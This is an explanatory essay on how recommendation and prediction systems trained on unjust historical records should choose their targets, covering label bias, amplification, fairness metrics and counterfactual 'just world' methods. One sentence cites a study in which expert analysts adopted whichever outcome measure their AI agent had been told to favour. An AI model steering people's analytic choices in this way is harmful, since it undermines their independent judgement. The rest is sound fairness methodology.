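# Choosing what recommendation algorithms should aim for when past outcomes are unjust

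## What is a recommender's target, and how can it carry an injustice?

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is a system that scores or ranks items or people and proposes the top ones to a user or an official. Recommenders order the songs on a streaming service, the candidates on a recruiter's screen, the profiles on a dating app such as Breeze and the job advertisements on Meta's platforms. Hospitals use similar systems to pick patients for extra care. Most recommenders learn from records of what people clicked, bought or chose, or whom they hired. These records describe the status quo, the existing pattern of outcomes. If discrimination or unequal opportunity shaped that pattern, a system that learns it accurately will tend to repeat it, and someone has to decide what the system should bring about instead. A system's target is the outcome its builders aim for, which need not match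 the data.

In an invented example, a professional networking site recommends engineers to recruiters. Half of its members are women, but women make up 30% of the members with the qualifications recruiters ask for. In the past, 20% of recruiters' clicks went to women. The site trained a model on those clicks, and women get 15% of the exposure in the model's lists. Exposure means the attention that comes with a place in the list, with higher places counting for more. These figures are not outlandish. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) notes that women earned 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010.

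### From a click to a ranking, and back to a click

The site first logs which profiles appeared in a search and which ones the recruiter opened. The log covers only people recruiters had a chance to see.

Next, the site's engineers choose a label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a survey of search and recommendation, separates explicit labels, such as ratings, from implicit ones, such as clicks, streams and purchases. What an implicit label means depends on the setting. In web search, a click suggests that the result was useful, but a news reader may get everything they wanted from the headline and never click. The recruiting site could use clicks, messages, interviews, hires or later job performance, and each might rank different candidates first. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence,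 and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a hiring example in which people with an immigrant background live, on average, further from work. A label that penalises lateness would count against them even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

The model then gives each engineer a score, usually an estimate of how likely a recruiter is to find the profile relevant. Clicks are an indirect guide to that, because recruiters click only on what they look at, and they look mostly at the top of the list. A common model of clicking therefore assumes:

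P(click) = P(the recruiter examines the profile) × P(the profile is relevant)

Engineers can correct the click data and recover relevance if they estimate how likely users are to examine each result. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, point out that researchers developed relevance scores to help searchers, and that designers of fair rankings later used them to measure what the ranked person deserves. What helps the searcher can differ from what the ranked person deserves. For example, a job seeker gains from reaching employers who are likely to hire them, while an employer gains from seeing qualified people who are likely to stay.

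The system then sorts the items, usually by the probability ranking principle, which puts them in decreasing order of their probability of relevance. On most standard measures this maximises usefulness to the searcher, so the rule already contains a target, the recruiter's convenience. In recommenders built on large language models, one word of the instruction can set the target. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies repeatedly pick 10 posts out of 100, drawing on 1,000 authors whose demographic details the researchers had verified. When the models saw only the text of the posts and were told to surface "controversial" ones, men were over-represented by 11.5 percentage points. When the instruction said "popular" or "engaging" instead, the gender skew was close to zero.

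A ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the averages differ by 0.03. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. If exposure at position j is 1/log₂(1 + j), the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, which is roughly the absolute difference between the average exposures; relative to the men, the women get 45% less. In a footnote, they add that the difference in relevance might itself come from 3% of employers being biased, but they set that problem aside.

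Finally, recruiters respond to the new lists and their clicks enter the log. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this loop, in which exposure shapes behaviour, behaviour shapes the training data, and the data reshape exposure. Suppose recruiters on the invented site now click on women and men at the same rate per unit of exposure. Women's share of clicks in the next log will still fall from 20% to 15%, although no recruiter treated anyone unequally in that round.

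### Why the list comes out unequal

A list of recommendations can be unequal because the label mismeasures what matters, because the algorithm exaggerates the pattern in its data, or because the data accurately record an unjust world. These causes need different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them.

The best-known case of a bad label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used system that selected patients for extra help by predicting their costs, as a stand-in for illness. Because of unequal access to care, white patients tended to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients, so at any given risk score the Black patients were considerably sicker. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with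 the manufacturer on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The remedy worked because health can be measured with more effort. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts health care with criminal justice, where re-arrest stands in for re-offending and nobody can observe the true rate of crime.

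A label can also mislead because earlier decisions changed the outcome it records. A patient who got intensive care may have done well because of it, and a model trained on that result will mark similar patients as low-risk. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models account for this when asked to write the prediction code. Without a hint in the prompt, six models never did so in the child-welfare and health-care tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of responses to an employment task. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99–100%. These failures matter because analysts may let an AI choose the label. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected whichever outcome measure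 their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

Amplification is a different fault. A system reproduces a pattern if its output is as unequal as the behaviour it learned from, and amplifies it if the output is more unequal. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, measure the relative change in a category's share between input and output:

bias disparity = (output share − input share) / input share

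On the invented site this is (15 − 20) / 20, or −25% for women; zero would mean that the recommendations simply reproduced the input. Tsintzou and colleagues simulated 1,000 users in two groups with opposite tastes, and an algorithm that recommended what similar users had chosen. When each group made 60% or less of its selections in its favoured category, the recommendations were no more lopsided than the input, and sometimes less. Above that level they became sharply more lopsided, until each group saw only its favoured category. Feeding accepted recommendations back into the data for five rounds widened the gap between such groups. In real film ratings, women leaned slightly towards romance, but the same algorithm's recommendations to them leaned towards action. So amplification depends on the algorithm and the mix of users as well as on the data. *Crank up the volume* (2019) likewise treats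 the dampening or strengthening of a bias as something to compare across algorithms.

The output can still be unequal when the label is sound and the algorithm adds no inequality of its own. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of redlining, the American housing policies that kept Black families from buying homes in wealthier neighbourhoods. Because of these policies, even a perfectly accurate survey of family wealth would show large racial gaps. Their paper distinguishes statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should be. More careful measurement corrects only statistical bias.

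Hiding the protected attribute from a model doesn't help much either. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which discrimination law forbids unjustified disadvantage. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, the models were not given authors' ages, yet they over-represented authors over 65 by 3.5 percentage points. The models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of the older authors' posts and 15% of those by authors aged 18 to 24.

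On the recruiting site, the fall from 20% to 15% is amplification. The figures alone don't show what caused the other two falls. In the fall from 30% to 20%, recruiters may have passed over qualified women, earlier rankings may have ranked them too low for recruiters to notice, or the qualification test may miss something that recruiters rightly care about. The fall from 50% to 30% could reflect unequal access to engineering courses, different free choices, or both.

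### Four baselines and three definitions

There is a serious argument for each figure. If the site owes recruiters the most useful list it can make, and its relevance estimates are right, then 15% is the share in the best list. Someone who thinks the site should pass on recruiters' choices without exaggerating them will pick 20%. The case for 30% is that only qualified people can do the job, and that recruiters' habits should not decide which of them get noticed. Anyone who believes that women would be half of the qualified pool if they had had the same chances will naturally take 50% as the baseline. Ekstrand and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two assumptions. One, "what you see is what you get", is that the data accurately represent what matters. The other, "we're all equal", is that discrimination produced the group differences in the data.

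Choosing a baseline means choosing a target distribution, the shares of exposure that groups or categories are meant to receive. Ekstrand and colleagues list several options for providers, the people or organisations whose items or profiles a system recommends. These include giving each group an equal share, or matching its share of all providers, of providers relevant to the search, or of society at large. They find no consensus among researchers on which to use.

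Three formal definitions cover most of this topic. In what follows, the site's lists contain only qualified members, and everyone is either a woman or a man.

Demographic parity is the condition that groups receive the same average outcome whatever their recorded labels. For exposure:

women's exposure / number of women = men's exposure / number of men

With equal numbers of members, women get 50%. Under the trained model the average woman has 15/85, or 18%, of the average man's exposure.

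Parity conditional on a chosen attribute applies the same test only among people who share that attribute. Yao and Huang give a version for yes-or-no predictions, in which people with the same true label must have the same chance of a positive prediction whatever their group. With qualification as the attribute, the condition for exposure becomes:

qualified women's exposure / number of qualified women = qualified men's exposure / number of qualified men

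Women then get a 30% share. At present, a qualified woman gets on average 41% as much exposure as a qualified man. The women's share depends on which attribute the site conditions on. If it used ten years of unbroken employment instead, their share could well be lower, and the site would be treating a career break for childcare as a neutral fact.

Exposure in proportion to merit brings in a measure of how good each candidate is:

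women's exposure / women's total merit = men's exposure / men's total merit

Singh and Joachims measure merit by average relevance and call the resulting constraint "disparate treatment", though in law that phrase refers to intentionally treating groups differently. If merit is measured by past clicks, women should get 20% of the exposure. The trained model gives them 15%, which is 71% as much exposure per click as men get. Here the result depends almost entirely on how merit is measured. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) allows merit to be relevance, its square or its square root, depending on the application. If all qualified women have the same number of clicks as each other, and so do all qualified men, squaring lowers the women's share to about 13%, which is less than the model gives them, while the square root raises it to about 25%. Correcting the clicks for past exposure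 could change the answer again. If women had only 20% of the exposure when they drew 20% of the clicks, recruiters found them as relevant as men, and their share in proportion to merit is 30%. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, concludes that how merit is understood depends on one's worldview and conception of equal opportunity.

No formula can pick the target, then, but the site still has to choose a target. Stray, Halevy and colleagues observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without defining the good, because the system needs an objective to optimise. The site therefore has to decide which target is right. It also has to decide who may choose it, because recruiters, engineers and the site's owners want different things and the public has an interest too. Research on fair recommendation has mostly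 neglected both questions. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications in *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) and found that most did not make clear what moral claim they were addressing or who was making it.

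## Is predicting past behaviour accurately a neutral target?

The recruiting site could decline to choose a target. It could train its model to predict recruiters' clicks as accurately as possible and leave questions of justice to others. Many developers do roughly this: as Baumann notes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), they typically optimise for accurate prediction and efficiency rather than fairness. The claim that this is neutral rests on an argument that people seldom spell out:

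1. What people did shows what they want.
2. A system that reproduces what they did adds nothing of its own.
3. Whoever adds nothing is not responsible for the result.

The argument has some appeal because nobody elected the site's engineers to decide how many women recruiters should meet, and following the data seems to keep their opinions out of the list. Public bodies have made similar claims. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) quote Austria's public employment service, the AMS, which called its system for profiling job seekers "objective" and "neutral" and said it reflected the "harsh realities" of the job market. They also quote the developers of PATTERN, a tool that scores criminal risk, who called it "a neutral assessment tool" because a standard measure of accuracy was nearly equal across racial groups.

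### What a record of behaviour shows

The best defence of the first premise is that people give something up when they act. A recruiter who opens a profile spends time on it and an employer who hires someone pays a salary, so their choices are probably better evidence of what they value than an engineer's guess. But the click log records only recruiters' choices, not what the candidates they passed over wanted. People also act within limits that others set, so their behaviour can badly mislead us about what they want or need, as it did with the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

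Obermeyer and three colleagues (2019) compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 white patients. They had the algorithm's scores, the data and objective behind those scores, and separate records of the patients' health, a combination outsiders rarely get. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the programme automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th. Scientific American reported in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that, among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

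The algorithm was doing the task its makers had set, because Black patients' recorded costs did match those of healthier white patients. Scientific American lists possible reasons for this, including lower incomes and the difficulty poorer patients have in reaching a clinic, even with insurance. A patient who could not get time off to see a doctor had the same low costs as one who felt fine. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the model would have passed a conventional test of validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

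The researchers simulated the effect on enrolment by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients were equally healthy, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes. They estimated from this simulation that Black patients' share of the places would more than double. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth. At the same risk scores, Black patients had nearly 50,000 more chronic conditions than white patients. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that retraining cut this excess by 84%, which is close to Chicago Booth's figure. A cut of that size would leave an excess of about 8,000.

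The programme aimed to help the sickest patients throughout, and only the label changed. Someone who believes in neutral prediction can therefore accept the whole study and reply that engineers should simply predict the right thing.

### What accurate reproduction adds

The second premise is most plausible for a system without amplification. If women drew 20% of the clicks and get 20% of the exposure, the site seems only to have passed on recruiters' choices. Weerts and colleagues identify three "neutrality fallacies" in this view: the assumptions that data, predictive models and the decisions based on them are each neutral. They mainly ask whether a correction for unfairness legally counts as positive action (the EU term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group to reduce inequality), but the fallacies also matter outside the law.

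Data depend on earlier decisions about what to measure and where to look. For instance, a bank's fraud analysts cannot inspect every transaction, so they inspect the ones that existing rules flag. The bank's records then over-represent the kinds of fraud the analysts already expected.

A model adds its own pattern of errors, which can differ between groups even when its scores are right on average for each. Suppose a model for screening CVs gives everyone a score of 0.8 or 0.2. Among both men and women, 80% of people with the high score are qualified, as are 20% of those with the low score. The high score goes to 60% of men and 30% of women, and the employer sees only those people. The employer then sees 86% of qualified men but only 63% of qualified women, along with 27% of unqualified men and 10% of unqualified women. Weerts and colleagues explain that these gaps arise when the share of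 qualified people, or base rate, differs between the groups and the model cannot perfectly separate qualified from unqualified people.

Somebody must also decide how to use a prediction. Austria's AMS gave less support to job seekers with more than a 66% chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months, and to those with under a 25% chance of finding six months' work within two years. People in the middle got additional help. Sweden uses similar forecasts to give more support to those with the worst prospects. Both policies are compatible with accurate forecasts, but the Austrian one gives less help to the people least likely to find work without it. According to Baumann, the Austrian algorithm systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people.

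Medical clinics often double-book patients who seem likely to miss appointments. Those who do turn up wait longer, and they come disproportionately from groups with high no-show rates. Research that Weerts and colleagues cite found that changing the objective to minimising the wait of the group that waits longest can reduce this disparity at a similar cost, without better predictions.

An algorithm that accurately reproduces a group's past results can still change an individual's future. When the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that fitted pupils' grades to their schools' earlier results. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, describe how this capped the marks of strong pupils at schools that had done badly before. Marks were distributed across schools much as in the past, but these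 pupils got lower marks than they deserved. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks in line with teachers' predictions, which fixed the technical fault but not the inequality between schools.

A defender of prediction can fairly reply that every recommender, whatever its target, needs labels, thresholds and a way to trade off errors. The fallacies mean that choosing the status quo as the target requires reasons, as any other choice would, but they do not prove that it is the wrong target.

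### Fairness tests that accept the record

Adding a fairness test may seem to supply those reasons, but many tests take the recorded outcomes for granted. Wachter and colleagues sort them by imagining a perfect predictor, whose output Ŷ equals the recorded label Y for every person. A measure is "bias-preserving" if this predictor always passes it, and "bias-transforming" if it can fail. Take equalised odds, a common measure, which requires for each value y of the label:

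P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, man)

With a perfect predictor, both sides are 1 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 0. A perfect predictor therefore satisfies the measure however few women have a positive label. Demographic parity is bias-transforming, because a perfect predictor fails it whenever the recorded rates of positive labels differ between groups. Wachter and colleagues count 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, two of them only if perfect prediction is possible without explicitly using the protected attribute.

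On the recruiting site, a bias-preserving test might flag the drop from 20% of clicks to 15% of exposure, because exposure does not match clicks, but it could not flag the drop from 30% of qualified members to 20% of clicks.

Bias-preserving measures are sometimes appropriate, despite their name. If the label is a good measure of illness, a hospital should want to preserve the differences in it. Bias-transforming measures can also do harm. Equal lending rates could leave people with loans they cannot repay, and the resulting bankruptcies would deepen the inequality. Wachter and colleagues still recommend bias-transforming measures, on the stated assumption that readers object to at least some existing inequality. Someone who does not can reject their conclusion. Their classification is most useful as a warning that somebody has to judge the label before relying on a test that assumes it is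 sound.

### Two worldviews and one set of data

Judging a label requires a view of the quality it stands in for. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, correctly measured, from the observed space, which contains the available stand-ins. For example, a college may care about applicants' grit but have only a questionnaire score. Much of the disagreement over baselines comes from two assumptions about these spaces, "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal".

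"What you see is what you get" means that measurement keeps people about as far apart as they really are. If d(p, q) is the true difference between two people, in the respects that matter for the decision, and d̂(p, q) is the difference between their records, then for every pair:

|d(p, q) − d̂(p, q)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. "We're all equal" means that any two groups G₁ and G₂ have nearly the same distribution in the construct space:

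W(G₁, G₂) < ε

Here W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average change that would turn one group's distribution into the other's.

Each worldview supports a different method. Under the first, treating people with similar records similarly ensures that similar people get similar results, at least where results come in degrees. A yes-or-no cut-off will always separate some people who are almost identical. Under the second, giving groups similar results keeps the process from distorting one group's standing relative to another's. Friedler and colleagues show that each method can produce unfair results under the other worldview. If the records are accurate, equalising groups puts some weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones. If the records understate one group, treating similar records alike carries the error into the decision. A site that trusts its click data is therefore assuming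 the first worldview, which is not a neutral choice.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two worldviews contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups. Both could also be wrong, because a real difference and a distorted measurement can occur together. *Fairness in Ranking* therefore treats the two worldviews as extremes.

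The data cannot show which point between those extremes is correct. Suppose that out of every 100 looks at a qualified profile, men's profiles draw 20 clicks and women's draw 12. If every profile got the same number of looks, women would receive about 20% of the clicks, as in the site's log. Perhaps only 12 of the 100 looks at women's profiles involved a good match, and recruiters clicked on all of them. There may instead have been 16 good matches, of which recruiters passed over four, or 20, as with the men, of which they passed over eight. The log would be the same in each case, and a larger log would not distinguish between them. Kusner and Loftus similarly argue that many different causal models could have produced a given data set, in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

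Evidence from outside the log can narrow the range. The site could show recruiters identical profiles under women's and men's names, much as Kusner and Loftus suggest for testing bias in medical advice. They caution that a name is easier to change than most aspects of something like ethnicity, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. For health costs, Weerts and colleagues suggest looking at research on access to care and checking costs against the number of active chronic conditions.

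Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect evidence. Under a second reading of "we're all equal", groups may differ today because of circumstances beyond their members' control, such as the quality of the local school, but decision-makers should treat them as equal anyway. The construct also depends on which point in a person's life it refers to. A college could admit people for their ability at 18 or for the potential they were born with, and measurement can't settle which it should care about.

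### How much damage a bad label does

Two papers from 2025 tested the effects of bad labels by using data in which the error was known. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, worked with seven data sets on subjects such as income, credit, re-offending and medical images. In one set of runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In another they kept the group but switched 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data alone. The main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a positive label whom the model correctly identifies. Four of the data sets show the range of results:

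| Data set and groups compared | No change | Group removed entirely | 20% of positive labels switched | All positive labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), men and women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Folktables (employment), white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

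In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as leaving out every woman. Leaving out the disadvantaged group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount only in the chest X-rays and in the income data when the comparison was by sex. Bad labels generally had the most effect where a person's group could almost be inferred from the other features, and less after the researchers removed the most revealing features. When a fifth of the positive labels were switched, leaving the disadvantaged group out gave a smaller gap than including it did in six of eight comparisons, though most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding people to a data set but labelling them carelessly can harm the group this was supposed to help.

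These results are strong evidence against the common advice to fix unfairness by collecting more data on under-represented groups, at least when nobody has checked the labels. They cannot show whether the original labels were just, because the "unbiased" test data were only data the researchers had not altered. The researchers treated existing records of income and re-offending as the truth.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for correcting such errors. A programmer states how the bias arose, for example that lenders wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants from poor neighbourhoods who could repay, and the model then learns to predict the outcome without that bias. On artificial data, it performed almost as well as a model trained on correct labels, and small errors in the stated size of the bias did little harm. However, the estimate of that size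 has to come from outside the biased data, such as from a small sample with correct labels. If a system learns both the bias and the right answers from the biased data, more than one solution fits equally well, as with the recruiters' clicks.

One of their tests used records of 856 students whose exam results were known, along with guesses about which students had passed. The guesses came from people whom earlier researchers had primed to be biased against boys, and the models learned from these guesses. The new method beat the other corrective methods when judged by the exam results, but appeared to do worse than them when judged by the biased guesses. A company that checks accuracy only against its own flawed record could easily reject the better model.

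### True records of unfair lives

Exam results were a reasonably good label to check against in that test, as illness was in the health study. Sometimes there is no better label than the recorded outcome. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of people who earn less because of discrimination at work and therefore default on loans more often. The bank has recorded the defaults correctly and has a legitimate interest in them. Kusner and Loftus make the same point about disabled borrowers whom employers refuse to hire.

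Hiring is a harder case, because each obvious label can reflect some injustice. Wachter and colleagues observe that records of past hires reflect the prejudices of past managers. Probation results can also be unjust, though they look more objective, because a hostile workplace can make people fail and the results cover only those whom a manager chose to hire. An employer could improve these labels and might still not find one free of injustice. It would then have to accept the inequality in the record or aim for something outside it, such as an estimate of what would have happened in a just world.

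Accurate prediction can still be useful. Sweden's employment service needs to know who is likely to stay unemployed, however unfair the reasons, in order to give those people more help. Its forecast should describe the world as it is, even though the service aims to change the outcome it forecasts.

### Who answers for a copied pattern

The third premise is partly reasonable, because the site did not close engineering courses to girls or teach recruiters their habits, and it would be odd to hold every business responsible for every injustice that shows up in its data. But people can be responsible for continuing a pattern as well as for starting it. Weerts and colleagues mention employers who base a new salary on the applicant's previous one. Such an employer carries the existing pay gap between men and women into the next job, even without adding to it. They also argue that if a recruiter's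 biased decision is discriminatory, a model that copies it is discriminatory too.

The claim that a recommender adds nothing of its own also gets weaker over time. After a few rounds of training on clicks that its own lists shaped, it is partly reproducing its earlier recommendations. What the developer knows matters too. Once the health algorithm's manufacturer had confirmed the bias and seen that a different label removed most of it, keeping the old label would have been a deliberate choice.

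The site's responsibility differs for each gap. It is clearly responsible for the fall from 20% to 15%, which its own model produced. It shares responsibility for the fall from 30% to 20% if it has good evidence that recruiters overlook qualified women and keeps ranking by their clicks. Its defence is strongest for the fall from 50% to 30%, which began before anyone joined the site. Recruiters' need for people who can do the job may justify leaving this last gap alone, but that is an argument about what the site owes recruiters and engineers, and the site would have to make it openly.

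## Could the target be what a just world would have produced?

An employer or site that rejects its own records as a target still needs something for its model to predict. One candidate is what would have happened in a counterfactual just world, a modelled world in which protected attributes have no unjust effect on people's features or outcomes. A bank would estimate how likely an applicant would be to repay if discrimination had never affected her pay. The recruiting site would predict whom recruiters would contact if women had had the same chances as men.

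Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, develop this idea from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Someone has to decide which differences between people matter for the task. For bail, a court might choose π, the probability that a defendant will re-offend. Suppose ethnicity raises π for some defendants, through their schooling or where they live. Society may decide to take responsibility for that effect rather than hold it against the defendant. The court should then use ψ, the probability that the same defendant would re-offend in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. A fair decision is s(ψ), where s is a rule that never reverses the order of people's probabilities. Statisticians can estimate ψ, but other people have to decide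 which attributes to protect, what makes people equal for the task, and which rule s to apply.

### Causal diagrams and two imagined worlds

A causal diagram draws an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second. A very simple one for the recruiting site has three arrows: sex → experience, experience → contact and sex → contact. "Contact" means that a recruiter gets in touch. An equation stands behind each affected variable:

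experience = f(sex, U₁)

contact = g(sex, experience, U₂)

U₁ and U₂ are background factors, such as talent and luck, that sex does not affect. The arrow from sex to contact represents a direct effect, for instance through a recruiter's prejudice, and the path through experience represents an indirect effect.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, had already used such diagrams to define a fair prediction as one that would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. For a person with protected attribute A = a and other features X = x, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every value y and every alternative a′:

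P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means the attribute takes the value a′. To work out the right-hand side, an analyst infers the person's background factors U from their record, changes the attribute, and recalculates everything it affects. The easiest way to satisfy the equation is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not affect.

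"Counterfactual Fairness" uses an example about red cars to show that using a protected attribute can make a prediction fairer. In the example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and are more likely to drive red cars. Members of one ethnic group are also more likely to drive red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. If the relationships are linear, a model that uses both colour and ethnicity is counterfactually fair, because knowing a driver's ethnicity lets it separate the group's preference for red cars from aggressive driving.

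Kusner and colleagues imagine changing a person's attribute while leaving society's causal links in place. Bothmann and colleagues keep the attribute and remove the causal links that start from it. They also train and test the model on the outcomes that would have occurred in that just world. Kusner and colleagues' model is still trained to predict the recorded outcome, but from fairer inputs, which makes it less accurate. On the records of 21,790 American law students, the typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. Bothmann and colleagues accept counterfactual fairness as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because a model that gave everybody the same score would satisfy it.

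### One engineer's score, step by step

No one has data from a just world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by "warping" real data. They give each person in the disadvantaged group the value held by someone at the same rank in the other group.

This example uses ten invented engineers on the recruiting site. The women have 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 years of experience (Ana is the one with 4), and the men have 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12. In past records, the chance of being contacted started at 10% for men and 4% for women, and rose by 4 percentage points for each year of experience.

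1. On the real data, Ana's score is 4 + (4 × 4) = 20%. This puts her eighth out of ten.
2. She ranks third among the women. The third man has seven years, so her corrected experience is seven years.
3. With seven years, the women's formula gives her 4 + (4 × 7) = 32%.
4. The analyst corrects the women's past outcomes in the same way, so a model trained on the corrected data has one formula for everyone, here the men's. It gives Ana 10 + (4 × 7) = 38%, the same as the third man, and she ties with him for fifth place.

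The method assumes that Ana would also rank third among women in a just world. That could be badly wrong if discrimination held back some women much more than others. The analyst also has to choose whether to move the women to the men's values or the men to the women's. Moving the men would remove the effect of sex just as well, and then Ana and the third man would both score 20%. The choice doesn't change their order in a list, but it could affect how many people get loans from a bank with a fixed cut-off.

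Bothmann and colleagues tried the method on records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of re-offending. They stress that this was an illustration with a simplified diagram. Non-white defendants' predicted risk fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, though it rose for 24% of them. For one 63-year-old man, the method changed 23 prior offences to 15, and his predicted risk fell from 83% to 30%. The predicted risk for a white woman with 30 prior offences fell from 94% to 53%. Her record stayed the same, but the retrained model gave prior offences about a third of their former weight. A court would need a much better-supported diagram before it could rely on changes this large to individual scores.

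### Why conflicting measures agree in a just world

Equalised odds asks for equal error rates across groups. Another common measure, predictive parity, asks that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both. The reason is a piece of arithmetic that links the share of positive predictions that are right to the base rate p, the true positive rate TPR and the false positive rate FPR:

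share right = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose that in both groups a model accepts 80% of the people who would repay a loan and 20% of those who wouldn't. If half of one group would repay but only 30% of the other would, then 80% of the accepted applicants in the first group would repay, compared with 63% in the second. Predictive parity fails even though the error rates are equal, because the groups' repayment rates differ.

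The conflict disappears when base rates are equal. In the world that Bothmann and colleagues describe, both groups also have the same mix of features and outcomes, because nothing in the diagram depends on the protected attribute. Any model that uses only those features will therefore give both groups the same rate of positive predictions (demographic parity) and the same error rates (equalised odds), and its positive predictions will be right equally often for both (predictive parity). Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) prove this in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*.

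The loss of accuracy can also disappear, depending on which labels the builders use to measure it. Suppose again that 16 out of 100 looks at women's profiles involved a good match, but recruiters clicked on only 12. A model that picks out all 16 makes four mistakes if it is scored against the clicks and none if it is scored against the good matches. A model that copies the clicks gets the opposite scores. Leininger and colleagues build on 2019 work by Wick, Panda and Tristan, who simulated fair labels and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together.

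To test this, Leininger and colleagues simulated a credit market in two worlds, a "real" one where the protected attribute had effects and a "just" one where it had none. They ran the simulation 25 times with 10,000 applicants in each world, then tried to recover the just world from the real one using the rank method and a similar method, fairadapt. They also applied both methods to 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The table leaves out fairadapt, whose results were much the same. In the fairness columns, 1 means no gap between the groups. The last column gives the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

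| Data used for training and testing | Positive predictions | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive parity | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated real world | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Simulated just world | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
| Simulated real world, corrected by rank | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
| Wisconsin mortgages, as recorded | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
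| Wisconsin mortgages, corrected by rank | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

In a separate test, they trained models on real-world data with a penalty for differences between the groups' average predictions. As they increased the penalty, the models did worse on real-world test labels and better on just-world ones. The same happened with the mortgages, though the changes were small.

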